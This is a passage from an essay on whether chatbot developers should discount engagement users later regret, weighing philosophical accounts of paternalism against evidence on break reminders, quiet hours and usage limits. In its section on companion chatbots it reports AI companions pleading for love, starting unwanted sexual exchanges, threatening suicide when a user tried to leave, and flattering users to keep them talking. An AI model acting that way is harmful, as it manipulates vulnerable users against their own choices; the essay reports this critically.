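A developer that gives weight to regret needs some reason to trust what people think afterwards over what they did. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offers one. He distinguished first-order desires, such as a desire to keep chatting, from second-order desires about which of one's desires to have or act on. In his best-known example, an unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. When he takes the drug, he is in a sense acting against his own will. Scanlon, another philosopher, finds one question running through Frankfurt's work, which is when a desire "belongs to" a person. Applied to chatbots, the argument might go like this:

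1. People have desires about what to do, and also desires about which of those to act on.
2. When someone acts on a desire that she does not want to act on, what she does is less truly her own choice than something she endorses.
3. People who regret a session were acting on a desire that they did not want to act on.
4. So a developer that gives regretted use less weight is respecting its users' own will.

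The third premise is often false. Frankfurt's addict has both desires at once, while regret comes later and may be new. One participant interviewed by Ahmed and colleagues knew about the overrun and "didn't do anything about it", which is close to the addict's situation. But another picked up her phone to relax before bed, lost track of time and found that two hours had gone by, so she may have had no conflict while she was scrolling. Other people stay up happily and change their minds when the alarm goes off. In their case, the argument gives no reason to prefer what they think in the morning to what they thought the night before.

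Critics also question the second premise, since a desire about desires is still only a desire. A man's only reason for wishing he did not enjoy talking to a chatbot might be that his father would have despised it. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt's later work turned to wholeheartedness, roughly not being divided against oneself, as good in its own right. This man may not be wholehearted either when he chats or when he condemns chatting, in which case his regret is no more his own than his enjoyment is.

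### What later gladness can justify

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines a common way of making decisions. One evening she was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. This seems like good reasoning, but she compares it with the case of a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl can predict that she would love her child and be glad she had him, yet it doesn't follow that she should conceive now. Harman's explanation has four steps:

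1. If the girl has the child, it will later be reasonable for her to be glad, because she will love him.
2. She does not love him yet, because he doesn't exist, so she does not have that reason now.
3. Her life would go much better if she waited.
4. So it can be reasonable to prefer something afterwards without its being reasonable to prefer it beforehand, and later gladness need not justify a choice.

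Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year may be sincerely glad she started. If Harman is right, her gladness does not show that she should have started, or that the developer was right to encourage the visits that made her attached. It is debatable whether attachment to a chatbot makes a preference reasonable in the way that love for a child does. But Harman also gives other reasons to distrust later gladness, including misleading evidence, which applies to the woman who is glad she cut off her brother.

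Harman thinks later gladness can be evidence that a choice was better, though it doesn't make the choice better. She will be glad that she worked on her paper because working was the better choice. Regret seems to work the same way. The tired user's regret is evidence that the late night was bad for him, but other facts, such as how he slept and what he got out of the conversation, could outweigh it.

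Harman leaves open whether people could also reasonably regret something that was best for them. A possible case is a man who talked to a chatbot through the worst weeks after his wife's death. The conversations helped, but he now finds them so painful to remember that he wishes they had never happened.

She also points out that people use "regret" to mean different things. Someone may mean that he would prefer, all things considered, not to have done what he did, or only that he recognises something bad about it. A user who says he regrets the late night might be sorry about the lost sleep but happy to make the same choice again. By the definition used so far, he does not regret his use, but a scale from 1 to 7 could easily record that he does. Developers could reduce this problem by asking people whether they would make the same choice again, knowing how it turned out.

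### Deciding on someone else's behalf

Harman mainly discusses people choosing for themselves, whereas a developer changes a chatbot for others. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, considers parents who reason in the equivalent way, "you'll be glad I did it". She gives the supposedly true example of an old circus clown whose father had broken his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The clown was grateful, but hardly anyone would say that this justified what his father did.

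Howard argues that the father's reasoning fails because he considers how his son would feel about only one of the options. He should also have asked how his son would feel about having his legs left alone. On her view, predicting that someone will be glad of a decision helps to justify it if that person would also have regretted the alternative, and if both attitudes would be reasonable.

Developers could test this by randomly giving some users a chatbot that winds down at the time they said they wanted to stop and others one that keeps going, then asking both groups about their evenings. If people were glad of the first version and regretted their time with the second, that would be a good argument for the first. If both groups were equally happy with the version they got, the developer would need some other reason to choose between them, such as an effect on sleep. Howard assumes that parents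 have the authority to decide for their children, but developers can't take such authority over their users for granted.

### When use produces its own approval

The clown's gratitude may be what the philosopher Jon Elster called an adaptive preference. As Howard explains it, people whose options shrink may unconsciously come to prefer something they can still have. The clown could not do many other jobs with his injuries, so even he may be unable to tell whether he truly values his life or has only grown used to it.

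A chatbot might have a similar effect. Suppose a man spends his evenings with a companion chatbot instead of his friends. After a while they stop inviting him out, and a year later he says he prefers the chatbot to people. If he has thought about it and approves, this is endorsed use, but the use helped produce his approval by leaving him with fewer alternatives.

A change in preference isn't enough to show that Elster's explanation applies. The person's other options must also have narrowed. Some people who come to prefer AI support after a month of using it may simply have discovered that they like it. A woman who was already housebound before she tried a chatbot may have excellent reasons to be glad of it, and the chatbot did not take anything away from her. In a related argument about deafness, Howard says that a mother can reasonably refuse to treat deaf people's contentment as mere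 adaptation, because the mother can reasonably deny that deafness in itself closes off worthwhile lives.

Without evidence about people's options, a developer could dismiss any approval it found inconvenient. It would help to know whether the man saw his friends less after he started using the chatbot, and whether he would still prefer the chatbot if they invited him out again.

Discounting can shape people's preferences as well. Howard discusses an example from John Rawls in which a psychiatrist's treatment changes a patient's beliefs so that she later approves of it. Rawls held that her approval could not justify the treatment. Howard thinks Rawls dismissed her approval too quickly, because upbringing also shapes the values by which people judge their upbringing, and they may still have good reasons for those values. Users of a chatbot that ends conversations early may likewise come to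 approve of short ones. Their approval would be stronger evidence if they could explain what they had gained, such as better sleep, than if they had merely forgotten what longer conversations were like.

### Shame about good use, and harm without regret

Shame may lead people to regret use that was good for them. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analyzed posts by Character.AI users and found 552, about 2.5% of the total, in which people felt ashamed or expected to feel ashamed if others found their private chats. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), about a third of the users of two chatbot systems reported negative consequences, including shame about their AI relationships. It also describes benefits, such as learning to manage emotions.

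People can be ashamed of being found out and still intend to do the same thing again, so shame is different from regret, though it can turn into regret. A man with a stammer might practise talking to a companion chatbot each evening and become more willing to speak up at work. Then a colleague sees the app and laughs at him, and that night he wishes he had never started. If the developer discounts those evenings because he regrets them, it treats the colleague's contempt as evidence that the practice was bad for him.

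Asking whether a user would still regret the conversations if nobody had found out would help to separate regret about the use itself from fear of other people's judgment. The question would not remove every case of shame, and it should not. A married man who hides a romantic chatbot from his wife may feel ashamed because he thinks he is being disloyal, and he would probably think so even if she never knew. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companion chatbots, reports moral conflict and distraction from schoolwork alongside the fear of other people's judgment. A single question about regret would not distinguish among the three.

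The opposite mistake is to miss harm that people never regret. Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted beliefs more than twice as often as signs of distorted actions, and most of the people with distorted beliefs showed no regret. They detected the two using different signs, so the ratio is not very reliable. But a developer that waited for regret would overlook most of the people who had come to believe that others were conspiring against them, and the woman who is still glad she broke with her brother.

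To include such people, the developer has to predict what they would think if they knew the facts. This is fairly easy in the woman's case, because one fact would change her mind. It is harder with the glad user whose late nights are putting her job at risk. If someone showed her that the chatbot, not her manager, was the problem, she might wish she had gone to bed earlier. Or she might say she would rather have the conversations than the job. In that case, neither her behaviour nor her informed judgment gives the developer any reason to discount her use, and limiting it for her own good would be hard paternalism.

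## How a developer discounts use, and whom its mistakes affect

A developer that decides to discount some use can change what it rewards in training, change how the chatbot talks, or interrupt the user before the next message. The table lists the main measures from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | What the user notices | What the user can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving engagement out of training | Usually nothing | Nothing |
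| Down-weighting use predicted to be regretted | Perhaps a gradual change in the replies | Nothing |
| Making the chatbot less clinging | Plainer endings, fewer pleas to stay | Sometimes the tone, through settings |
| Break reminder | A message during a long session | Everything, usually with one tap |
| Default limit | The chatbot stops at a preset time | Everything, by changing the setting |
| Hard cap | The chatbot stops and stays closed | Nothing until the cap resets |
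| Removing a feature | A character, function or model is gone | Nothing, short of changing products |

Changing a chatbot's replies through training is among the mildest measures a developer can take, but also among the hardest for users to undo. Users can dismiss a reminder in a second, but those who preferred last month's replies can't reverse the training and may not know it happened.

### What developers have tried

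OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent. Anthropic may have avoided doing so partly by not collecting the figure. According to Engadget's *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard*, the company had no internal system for measuring time spent on Claude when it began building a page that shows people how they use the chatbot. Without that figure, a company can't train on time spent, but it could still train on return visits or message counts. A chatbot may also be hard to leave even if its developer excludes all engagement measures from training. If users give a thumbs up to the flattering replies that keep them talking, training on those ratings will favour such replies.

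Published examples of developers giving less weight to use that people later regret are harder to find. Chai's scoring model comes fairly close, because it marked down replies that users had asked the chatbot to redo. But users disliked those replies at once, whereas someone who stays up late chatting may not regret it until the next morning.

The case for making chatbots less clingy is clearest for companions. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* draws on diaries by and interviews with 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Some companions begged for love or started sexual interactions that the user did not want, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* quotes a message warning a user that they would lose "the love we shared". Removing such messages is hardly paternalistic, since it removes pressure that the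 product was putting on the user's choice.

It is harder to say which ordinary questions and offers count as clinging. In Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers from the American children's media group sent the same mental-health prompts to ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers. Among replies to the prompts that psychiatrists thought warranted crisis help, the share containing a question fell from nearly all to 13%, and the share ending with one fell from 28% to 2%. Many of the missing questions had been safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint. Replies still ended with invitations to keep talking. The test can't show why the questions disappeared, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the tests. But a developer that penalised every closing question to make its chatbot easier to leave could well lose the same safety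 checks.

The next two measures differ mainly in what happens if the user does nothing. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes tools that are off until someone turns them on. A user who opens Claude during quiet hours sees a reminder that they set this time aside, and can choose "Continue". Quiet hours are a mild form of precommitment because users set them themselves. If Anthropic instead started quiet hours at midnight for everyone and made people change a setting to continue, they would be a default limit. Users who are glad of their late-night use could switch it off once, so it would mostly affect people who never open their settings.

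ChatGPT's Quiet Hours are closer to a hard cap, at least for a teenager whose parent has set them. The app shuts down for the scheduled period, and the only workaround Common Sense Media's testers found was changing the device's time zone.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, considered a smaller lockout, in which the chatbot withheld each reply until a waiting period had passed. They dropped the idea because a long wait seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment. But they were trying to keep writers involved in their own work, and they accept that such delays may suit a product meant to help people stop.

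Removal leaves users with the least choice. The best-known case is OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a model to which many people had become attached, and another is Character.AI's sudden restrictions on minors. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) notes that abrupt restrictions can make users feel that a companion has died. Many of the teenagers whose posts it analysed already wanted to cut down and were asking others how. Removal made the decision for them, when a gradual limit might have helped them cut down themselves.

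### A score that discounts predicted regret

A developer that wants to down-weight regretted use in training has to put a number on it. One simple way is to score each style of reply like this:

Score = *E* × (1 − *λr*)

Here *E* is the average minutes of use, *r* is the share of those minutes that the developer predicts users will regret, and *λ* is the discount. Regretted minutes count in full when *λ* is 0 and not at all when it is 1. The formula is only an illustration, and no company has published it as its own.

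Suppose response style A earns 40 minutes, half of which people regret, while style B earns 25 minutes, a tenth of which they regret.

| Discount (*λ*) | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 25 | A |
| 0.5 | 30 | 23.75 | A |
| 1 | 20 | 22.5 | B |

When *λ* is 0, A leads B by 15 minutes. Raising *λ* to 1 subtracts 20 minutes from A and 2.5 from B, a difference of 17.5, so A's lead disappears when *λ* reaches 15/17.5, or about 0.86. A developer that gave regretted minutes half weight would still choose A. It could truthfully say that it discounts regretted use while releasing the same chatbot it would have released without the discount.

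The discount could also be larger than 1, since regretted time may deprive the user of sleep or something else of value. If *λ* were 2, each regretted minute would cancel out one good minute, so A would score 0 and B would score 20. Kleinberg and colleagues say that a platform has to decide how heavily to rely on engagement, and *λ* is one way to express that decision. The developer can't get the value of *λ* from usage data, because it depends on how bad the developer thinks regretted time is.

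The result also depends on predicting *r* accurately. At a discount of 1, B scores only 2.5 minutes higher than A. If people actually regret 40% of their time with A instead of 50%, A's score is 24, which is higher than B's, and the developer has chosen the wrong style. Training can also make the predictions worse. If *r* comes from a survey at the end of each session, the chatbot can raise its score by telling people how much they have achieved that evening, whether or not they will agree the next day.

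### When the prediction is wrong

A reminder or a cap requires a decision about a particular session. Suppose people will regret 100 of 1,000 sessions, and a classifier flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It correctly flags 80 sessions, misses 20, and wrongly flags 90. Only about 47% of its 170 flags are correct, because the sessions people won't regret outnumber the ones they will by nine to one.

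The same classifier would do much better among people who often regret their use. If they regretted 500 sessions out of 1,000, it would flag 450, and 400 of those flags would be correct. This is a reason to offer such a tool first to people who say they have trouble stopping.

Real predictions may be much worse. The imaginary classifier would rank a regretted session above an unregretted one 85% of the time, counting ties as half right. The figure for Ahmed and colleagues' model is about 74% with a person's own data and about 56% without it.

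How much the mistakes matter depends on what the developer does with a flag. If it ends every flagged session, the 90 mistakes outweigh the 80 successes, assuming that ending a session someone would have regretted does as much good as ending one they valued does harm. If it shows a reminder instead, the 90 users can tap "Keep chatting" and lose only a second or two, so the reminder may be worthwhile even if only a few of the other 80 stop. A developer with a poor classifier therefore has good reason to use only measures that people can dismiss.

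The errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. A nurse who works nights might talk to a chatbot for an hour after her shift, as someone else might after dinner. If the classifier treats use at 3 a.m. as a warning sign, it will be wrong about her several times a week, while an office worker may never notice the problem.

### One model for everyone

A wrongly timed reminder bothers one person, but a mistake in training affects people who had nothing to do with it, because a developer usually trains one model on data from many users and gives it to all of them. If the developer uses the tired user's regret to train the model to bring conversations to a close, the model will do the same with the glad user.

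This can happen even when every prediction is correct. Suppose 100 users each use a chatbot with style A for 40 minutes. Half of them regret all 40 minutes, and the other half regret none. When the developer switches to style B, everyone stays for 25 minutes. The users who liked A regret none of that time, so they have 15 fewer unregretted minutes than before. The others regret 5 minutes, so they have 20 more. Average unregretted time rises by 2.5 minutes, so B scores higher when the discount is 1. But the score doesn't show that half of the users are worse off by the same measure.

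Kleinberg and colleagues recognise that people differ in this way, noting that some party guests find nuts a problem while others do not. There is some evidence of such differences among chatbot users. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform gave its chatbot a more relational persona. In their first session, people who had come to socialise and people who had come to explore a subject both exchanged about 18% more rounds of messages, when the researchers counted a session as over after an hour of inactivity. The persona also increased the number of files and goals in the explorers' first sessions by about 20%. Afterwards, it brought the socialisers back more often but had no significant effect on how often the explorers returned.

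The experiment did not measure regret, so the extra visits may have been good for the socialisers. But if a developer thought otherwise and removed the persona for everyone, the explorers might well get less done. Sudden changes can also hurt people who were content with what they had. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study that found some users of AI companions grieve after a personality update.

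### Personal settings and what they reveal

If people want different things from the same model, a developer can let them choose. Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that users can already adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. A tired user could choose a brisk chatbot that never asks a closing question, while someone who likes the chatbot as it is could leave it unchanged.

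Chen and Gero found a similar need for choice when they tested six ways of making a chatbot slower or harder to use on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One design revealed each reply for only 15 seconds at a time, and another answered only with questions. All six made the tasks take longer and feel like more work, but they made people feel the writing was more their own. The same constraint could help or hinder, depending on a person's goal and way of working.

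Settings help only people who use them. In a survey of 109 people reported in *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (Sarker, Dey and Mukta, 2025), 19.3% were unwilling to use any app that limits phone use, because they did not want restrictions or found the apps annoying. Someone who finds a chatbot hard to leave may also choose settings that make leaving harder. A limit that a user sets at breakfast reflects what he thinks of his late nights, but he may remove it at midnight for the same reason that he keeps chatting. A developer could address this by letting users tighten a limit at once but making them wait until the next day to loosen it.

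Some settings need very little data. A timer only has to detect when someone is using the chatbot. Parents who set Quiet Hours cannot read their teenager's conversations, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, and the limit works without that access.

Automatic adjustment is more intrusive. To predict a user's regret accurately, a developer would probably need a history of that user's sessions and how they felt about them. A leak of this record could embarrass the user, and a less scrupulous company could use it to identify who finds its product hardest to resist. Even tools for self-reflection can depend on stored conversations. Claude's usage recap works only if memory of past chats is on, and Anthropic offers no separate switch for the recap. But the company generates a recap only when the user opens the page, and the break reminders work without it.

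### Whether break reminders work

Break reminders avoid most of these problems because they don't change the model and users can ignore them. They are useful only if some users follow them, and there is little evidence on whether they do. No randomised trial of break reminders in a chatbot appears to have been published.

In the closest test, by Common Sense Media, testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts to ChatGPT for Teens. Each came in a single conversation of more than 150 messages, which took about an hour and a half. The testers saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts split across several chats. The reminders therefore seemed to depend on the length of one chat rather than the total time a person spent using ChatGPT, so someone could unintentionally avoid them by starting a new chat.

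That doesn't match what OpenAI had announced. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reported that the reminder would appear after 90 minutes of use within three hours, somewhat earlier than the two hours in China's rules. OpenAI released some of the features more than four weeks after announcing them, so the testers may have been using an unfinished version. Common Sense Media also concluded that break and homework reminders "rarely change the outcome" of conversations. It based the homework finding on 80 runs in which ChatGPT completed every assignment. The evidence on breaks is only two reminders, shown to testers working through a list of prompts, so it doesn't show what a tired teenager would do.

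Some users find reminders annoying. In 2026, Claude began telling people to get some rest, sometimes several times in one night. Fortune (2026) reported that some users found this considerate while others were irritated, partly because Claude often got the time wrong. One user said it tended to tell them to go to bed at about 8:30 in the morning. These accounts are anecdotal, and remarks within a conversation may bother people more than a pop-up does. Still, the accounts suggest that a chatbot should at least check the time before telling someone to rest.

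Wording probably matters too. When people feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose, they often want the forbidden thing more, which psychologists call reactance. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) asked 158 people to imagine themselves in everyday situations, such as planning to eat a burger, and then had a chatbot suggest something better. Blunt instructions provoked more anger and a stronger sense of lost freedom than polite suggestions, which were generally the most persuasive but which people found dull. OpenAI's reminder is phrased as a question, in the polite style, so it is unlikely to anger many people, though they may soon stop noticing it. The study used imaginary choices about things like food and shopping, and stopping an enjoyable conversation may be harder.

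People can also notice a warning without acting on it. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that flagged problems such as flattery, overconfidence or claims to have feelings. After two weeks, nearly all of them said they were more aware of the risks, but the researchers found no clear change in how they used chatbots overall. One participant did report putting less emotion into her messages once she saw how often the chatbot flattered her. The extension flagged risky replies rather than long sessions. It also reduced users' privacy by sending each exchange and some of the recent conversation to another language model for checking.

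A reminder can also do harm if it carries the wrong message. Some laws require companion chatbots to remind users that they are not human. In University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius warns that this could make isolated people feel even more alone, because it reminds them that their one source of support isn't a person. A message that only suggests a break carries less of that risk, although someone with nobody else to talk to might still feel rejected by it.

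There is better evidence about longer breaks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for a day (estimated effect −0.10, *p* = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. They had agreed to a much longer break than a reminder is meant to prompt, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a pop-up would help.

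Discounting use that people regret can miss use that replaces contact with other people. Most of these participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity, and some said that during the break they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet has little reason to regret it, so a classifier trained on regret would not discount that session. But without ChatGPT, he might have asked a colleague, and they might have gone for coffee.

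## Arguments for and against discounting chosen use

A developer that leaves engagement out of training still lets people use its chatbot for as long as they like. A user who is glad to stay until one in the morning can still do so, though the chatbot may do less to keep her there. If this is not paternalism, the developer needs no special justification for it, and the arguments about paternalism apply only to stronger measures such as usage limits.

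### Whether declining to optimise is paternalism

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks someone acts paternalistically if they act on the belief that they "know[] better than the agent" about a matter that is the agent's to decide, as Groll reports in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012). Most definitions require a paternalist to be trying to benefit someone, but Shiffrin thinks this is a mistake.

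On this definition, two developers could make the same change and only one of them would be acting paternalistically. Suppose both stop rewarding long sessions, one because it thinks its users are bad at deciding how to spend an evening, and the other because it does not want to make money from people who are too tired to stop. Only the first has substituted its own judgement for that of its users.

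Shiffrin used her account to defend a rule of contract law that lets judges refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. Critics call the rule paternalistic because it protects people from deals they agreed to. But a judge can refuse because she does not want to help one party exploit the other, whatever she thinks of the weaker party's choices. A company could give the same reason for not training its chatbot to plead with people who want to leave.

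A developer can be paternalistic even if it only leaves something out. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, builds on Shiffrin's view and argues that omissions can be paternalistic, as when someone withholds information from a person for that person's own good. A developer can also be paternalistic if users never find out what it did. Groll imagines a woman, Sabina, who secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. Ernest has never considered that anyone might do this, so she isn't overriding any wish of his, but Groll still thinks she is acting paternalistically. A developer is in the same position as Sabina if it changes its training without telling users because it thinks they stay too long.

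Most companies have several motives, which are hard to check. A developer could describe almost any restriction as a refusal to exploit people, so Shiffrin's account is more useful to developers examining their own reasons than to outsiders judging those reasons.

Another defence is that a developer has to train its chatbot towards something. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made this argument about a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) recount in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Sunstein and Thaler say it makes no sense for the cafeteria's director to try to give customers what they would choose on their own, because what they choose depends on where she puts the food. They conclude that she should arrange the food in the way she thinks is best for the customers.

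Like the cafeteria director, a chatbot developer will influence what people choose. How long people stay depends on whether the developer rewards the chatbot for return visits, high ratings or correct answers, and no amount of use counts as the natural one. But this influence doesn't require the developer to judge how long people ought to stay. The developer could reward the chatbot for doing what users ask and accept whatever session length results, just as the cafeteria director could rotate the dishes.

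The glad user might object that by replacing a chatbot she liked, the company has influenced how she spends her evenings, whatever its motives and however unavoidable the choice. She is right about the effect. But the tired user could make the same complaint about a chatbot tuned to hold his attention, so her objection does not favour designing for engagement. The change also need not affect her much, because she can still choose to keep chatting, just as customers can still order a last round at a bar that has stopped pressing them to have one.

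A user's complaint of paternalism is stronger if the chatbot refuses to continue, or if she has nowhere else to go. A user attached to a particular companion can't take it to a competitor, so she has fewer alternatives than someone who wants help with spreadsheets.

Leaving engagement out of training is not necessarily paternalistic. Giving less weight to time that the developer predicts people will regret is closer to paternalism, because the developer has to judge which use they will regret, and they judged differently when they chose it.

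### Mill's case for leaving adults alone

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody may compel adults of sound mind for their own good. One of his reasons was that people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than outsiders do. A developer can see that someone is chatting at 3 a.m., but not that she is a nurse who has just finished a night shift. Mill also thought that people improve their judgement by using it. A user who notices that he sleeps badly after late conversations and decides to stop earlier learns something he would not learn if the chatbot wound the conversations down without telling him.

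Mill thought that choosing has some value apart from its results. In a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that a man's way of arranging his life is the best one for him because it is "his own mode", whatever its merits in itself. On this view, although the glad user's evenings may be a mediocre use of her time, she could still lose something if a company improved them for her.

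Mill expected people to speak up when they thought someone was making a mistake. Cholbi points out that he permits reasoning, persuading and entreating, but rules out compulsion. A message telling a user that he has been chatting for two hours is mild persuasion, while a cap on his time is compulsion. Retraining the chatbot is neither, since it gives the user no reasons and doesn't force him to do anything. Cholbi argues that the central issue is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. If so, a quiet change in training may be more objectionable than a blunt message, even though it is less annoying. But training a chatbot to keep people talking also bypasses their reasoning, so someone who objects to one kind of training on these grounds should object to both.

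Apart from children, Mill made an exception for people who want to sell themselves into slavery, because that would end the freedom he wanted to protect. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the more general argument that restricting someone's autonomy now can preserve more of it later. A few late nights with a chatbot are far from slavery. Dependence so strong that someone could no longer stop might be closer, but then the reason to intervene would be the loss of control, whether or not the person regretted the use.

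His argument from self-knowledge is somewhat weaker for products that companies test on large numbers of people. Meta learned from week-long trials which versions of its characters people used more, and no single user could have learned this from her own conversations. But a company can know what keeps a person talking without knowing what is good for her. The company's advantage is a better reason to tell users what it has found than to decide for them.

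### When a choice is voluntary enough

The philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted most of Mill's position and tried to work out when a choice is a person's own. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he counts a choice as less voluntary if the person is incompetent, pressured, manipulated, mistaken about the facts, or in a temporary state such as exhaustion or strong emotion. Few choices are perfectly voluntary, so he asks whether a choice is voluntary enough, and he sets a higher standard when the possible harm is more serious or harder to reverse. If a choice falls short of that standard, he would allow only soft paternalism.

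The tired user's decision to keep chatting at half past midnight is not fully voluntary. But he risks only one bad morning, which he can make up for with an early night. Feinberg sets a low standard of voluntariness for a choice like that, and the user probably meets it. If fatigue alone disqualified him, other people could overrule almost any decision made late in the evening. It is less clear how to apply the test to harm that builds up over a year of such nights, when each decision risks so little.

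The user who has lost track of the time is an easier case, because the chatbot can correct her in a sentence.

Feinberg was writing about what the criminal law may forbid. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* observes that he does not seem to take a position on whether private individuals may act on paternalistic reasons. It gives the example of someone who exaggerates the dangers of smoking so that a friend will not smoke. A chatbot that told a user it was 2 a.m. when it was only midnight would be doing much the same thing. The user might sleep better, but hardly anyone would want a developer to build such a chatbot. Paternalism by a company can therefore be objectionable even though the company is not a government.

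### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein are more willing to accept paternalism, provided that people remain free to choose. In *Nudge* (2008), they recommend presenting choices in ways that predictably affect what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. The aim is to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares nudges to a GPS device, which suggests a route to a destination the driver has chosen. He calls this paternalism about means, not ends. He distinguishes three kinds of case: those where people already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them satisfy it, those where people have a self-control problem and the nudge helps them overcome it, and those where people would be content with the results of more than one nudge or where the nudge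 itself shapes what they later prefer.

Some people know what they want but don't act on it. Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but never gets round to it, and she is very glad when the university starts enrolling everyone automatically. A chatbot user who means to be in bed by midnight but forgets the time is in a similar position, and would probably welcome a reminder.

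Others know they have trouble with self-control. Ted, for example, smokes and wishes he had never started. When the government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets, he can't bear to look at them and gladly quits. The tired user is like Ted if he has tried to stop using the chatbot at midnight and failed, and would be grateful for something that made stopping easier.

In the remaining cases, people have no settled preference until the nudge creates one. Mary's default health plan is cheap and basic, and she likes it. If her default had been an expensive, generous plan, she would have liked that just as much. Chatbot habits may often form this way. Suppose a new user's chatbot stops after thirty minutes unless she changes a setting. She gets used to short conversations and is happy with them. Without the limit, she might have got used to ninety-minute conversations and been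 just as happy. Howard's test, which compares how people would feel about each option, would end in a tie.

Sunstein accepts that in such cases people's own judgement does not give a single answer. Whoever designs the choice then has to look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. He thinks the standard is still useful because it rules out some designs. If an employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria and people take them but dislike them, the change fails the standard.

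Groll distinguishes between giving a person's will a great deal of weight and letting it settle the matter. A developer that surveys users about regret and trains on the answers is only giving their will weight, since it may set those answers aside if other data seem more important. If it instead lets a user set a bedtime, and keeps to it because he set it, his will settles the matter. Groll argues that when a competent person's own good is at stake, even doing what he wants can be disrespectful if his wishes were only one consideration among others.

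### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Thaler and Sunstein need a way to find out what people would choose if they weren't making mistakes. Infante and colleagues call the usual method preference purification. An economist takes a person's choices, removes the effects of inattention, ignorance, poor reasoning and weak self-control, and treats what is left as what the person really wants. Infante and colleagues object that this pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The method's defenders assume that this inner agent has consistent preferences, but nobody has explained how it thinks.

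To test the assumption, they imagine Joe, an ordinary man who takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but also perfect self-control, unlimited attention and every relevant piece of information. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. But there may be no correct way to weigh pleasure against health, in which case he can't work out which to take by reasoning. If he then picks whichever is in front, he has not made a mistake. So removing Joe's errors need not reveal a fixed preference for either food.

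The tired user could have all of SuperReasoner's powers and still have conflicting preferences. At midnight he might choose another half hour of conversation, knowing precisely how he will feel in the morning, and at eight o'clock he might prefer to have slept. Kleinberg and colleagues would side with his more reflective self. Infante and colleagues doubt that reflection can settle the conflict, because slow, deliberate thinking probably evolved later than quick reactions and to support them, so there is no particular reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

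In a field experiment, Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch. Being hungry today is not a good reason to want a chocolate bar next week, so at least some of these choices were mistaken. But the experiment doesn't show whether the workers were too keen on chocolate in the afternoon or too strict with themselves after lunch. Similarly, a developer that asks users at breakfast whether they regret their earlier chatbot use can't tell from the answer whether they were too keen at the time or are being too strict at breakfast.

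Infante and colleagues accept that people sometimes make mistakes, such as paying more than they need to for identical electricity. They also accept that it may be reasonable to think of a drug user who keeps trying and failing to quit as being in conflict with himself. Similarly, a chatbot user who spends an hour getting an answer she could have had in five minutes has made a mistake like the electricity customer's. Someone who has deleted and reinstalled an app four times resembles the drug user, and his behavior gives the developer a good deal of evidence about what he wants.

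*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. The paper relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how he reasons. If a man wants to be rested tomorrow, believes that he won't be if he stays up, and stays up anyway, an observer can see the conflict without supposing that a perfect reasoner lives inside him. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of bad psychology, but it leaves a practical difficulty, because the man could remove the conflict either by going to bed or by caring less about being rested.

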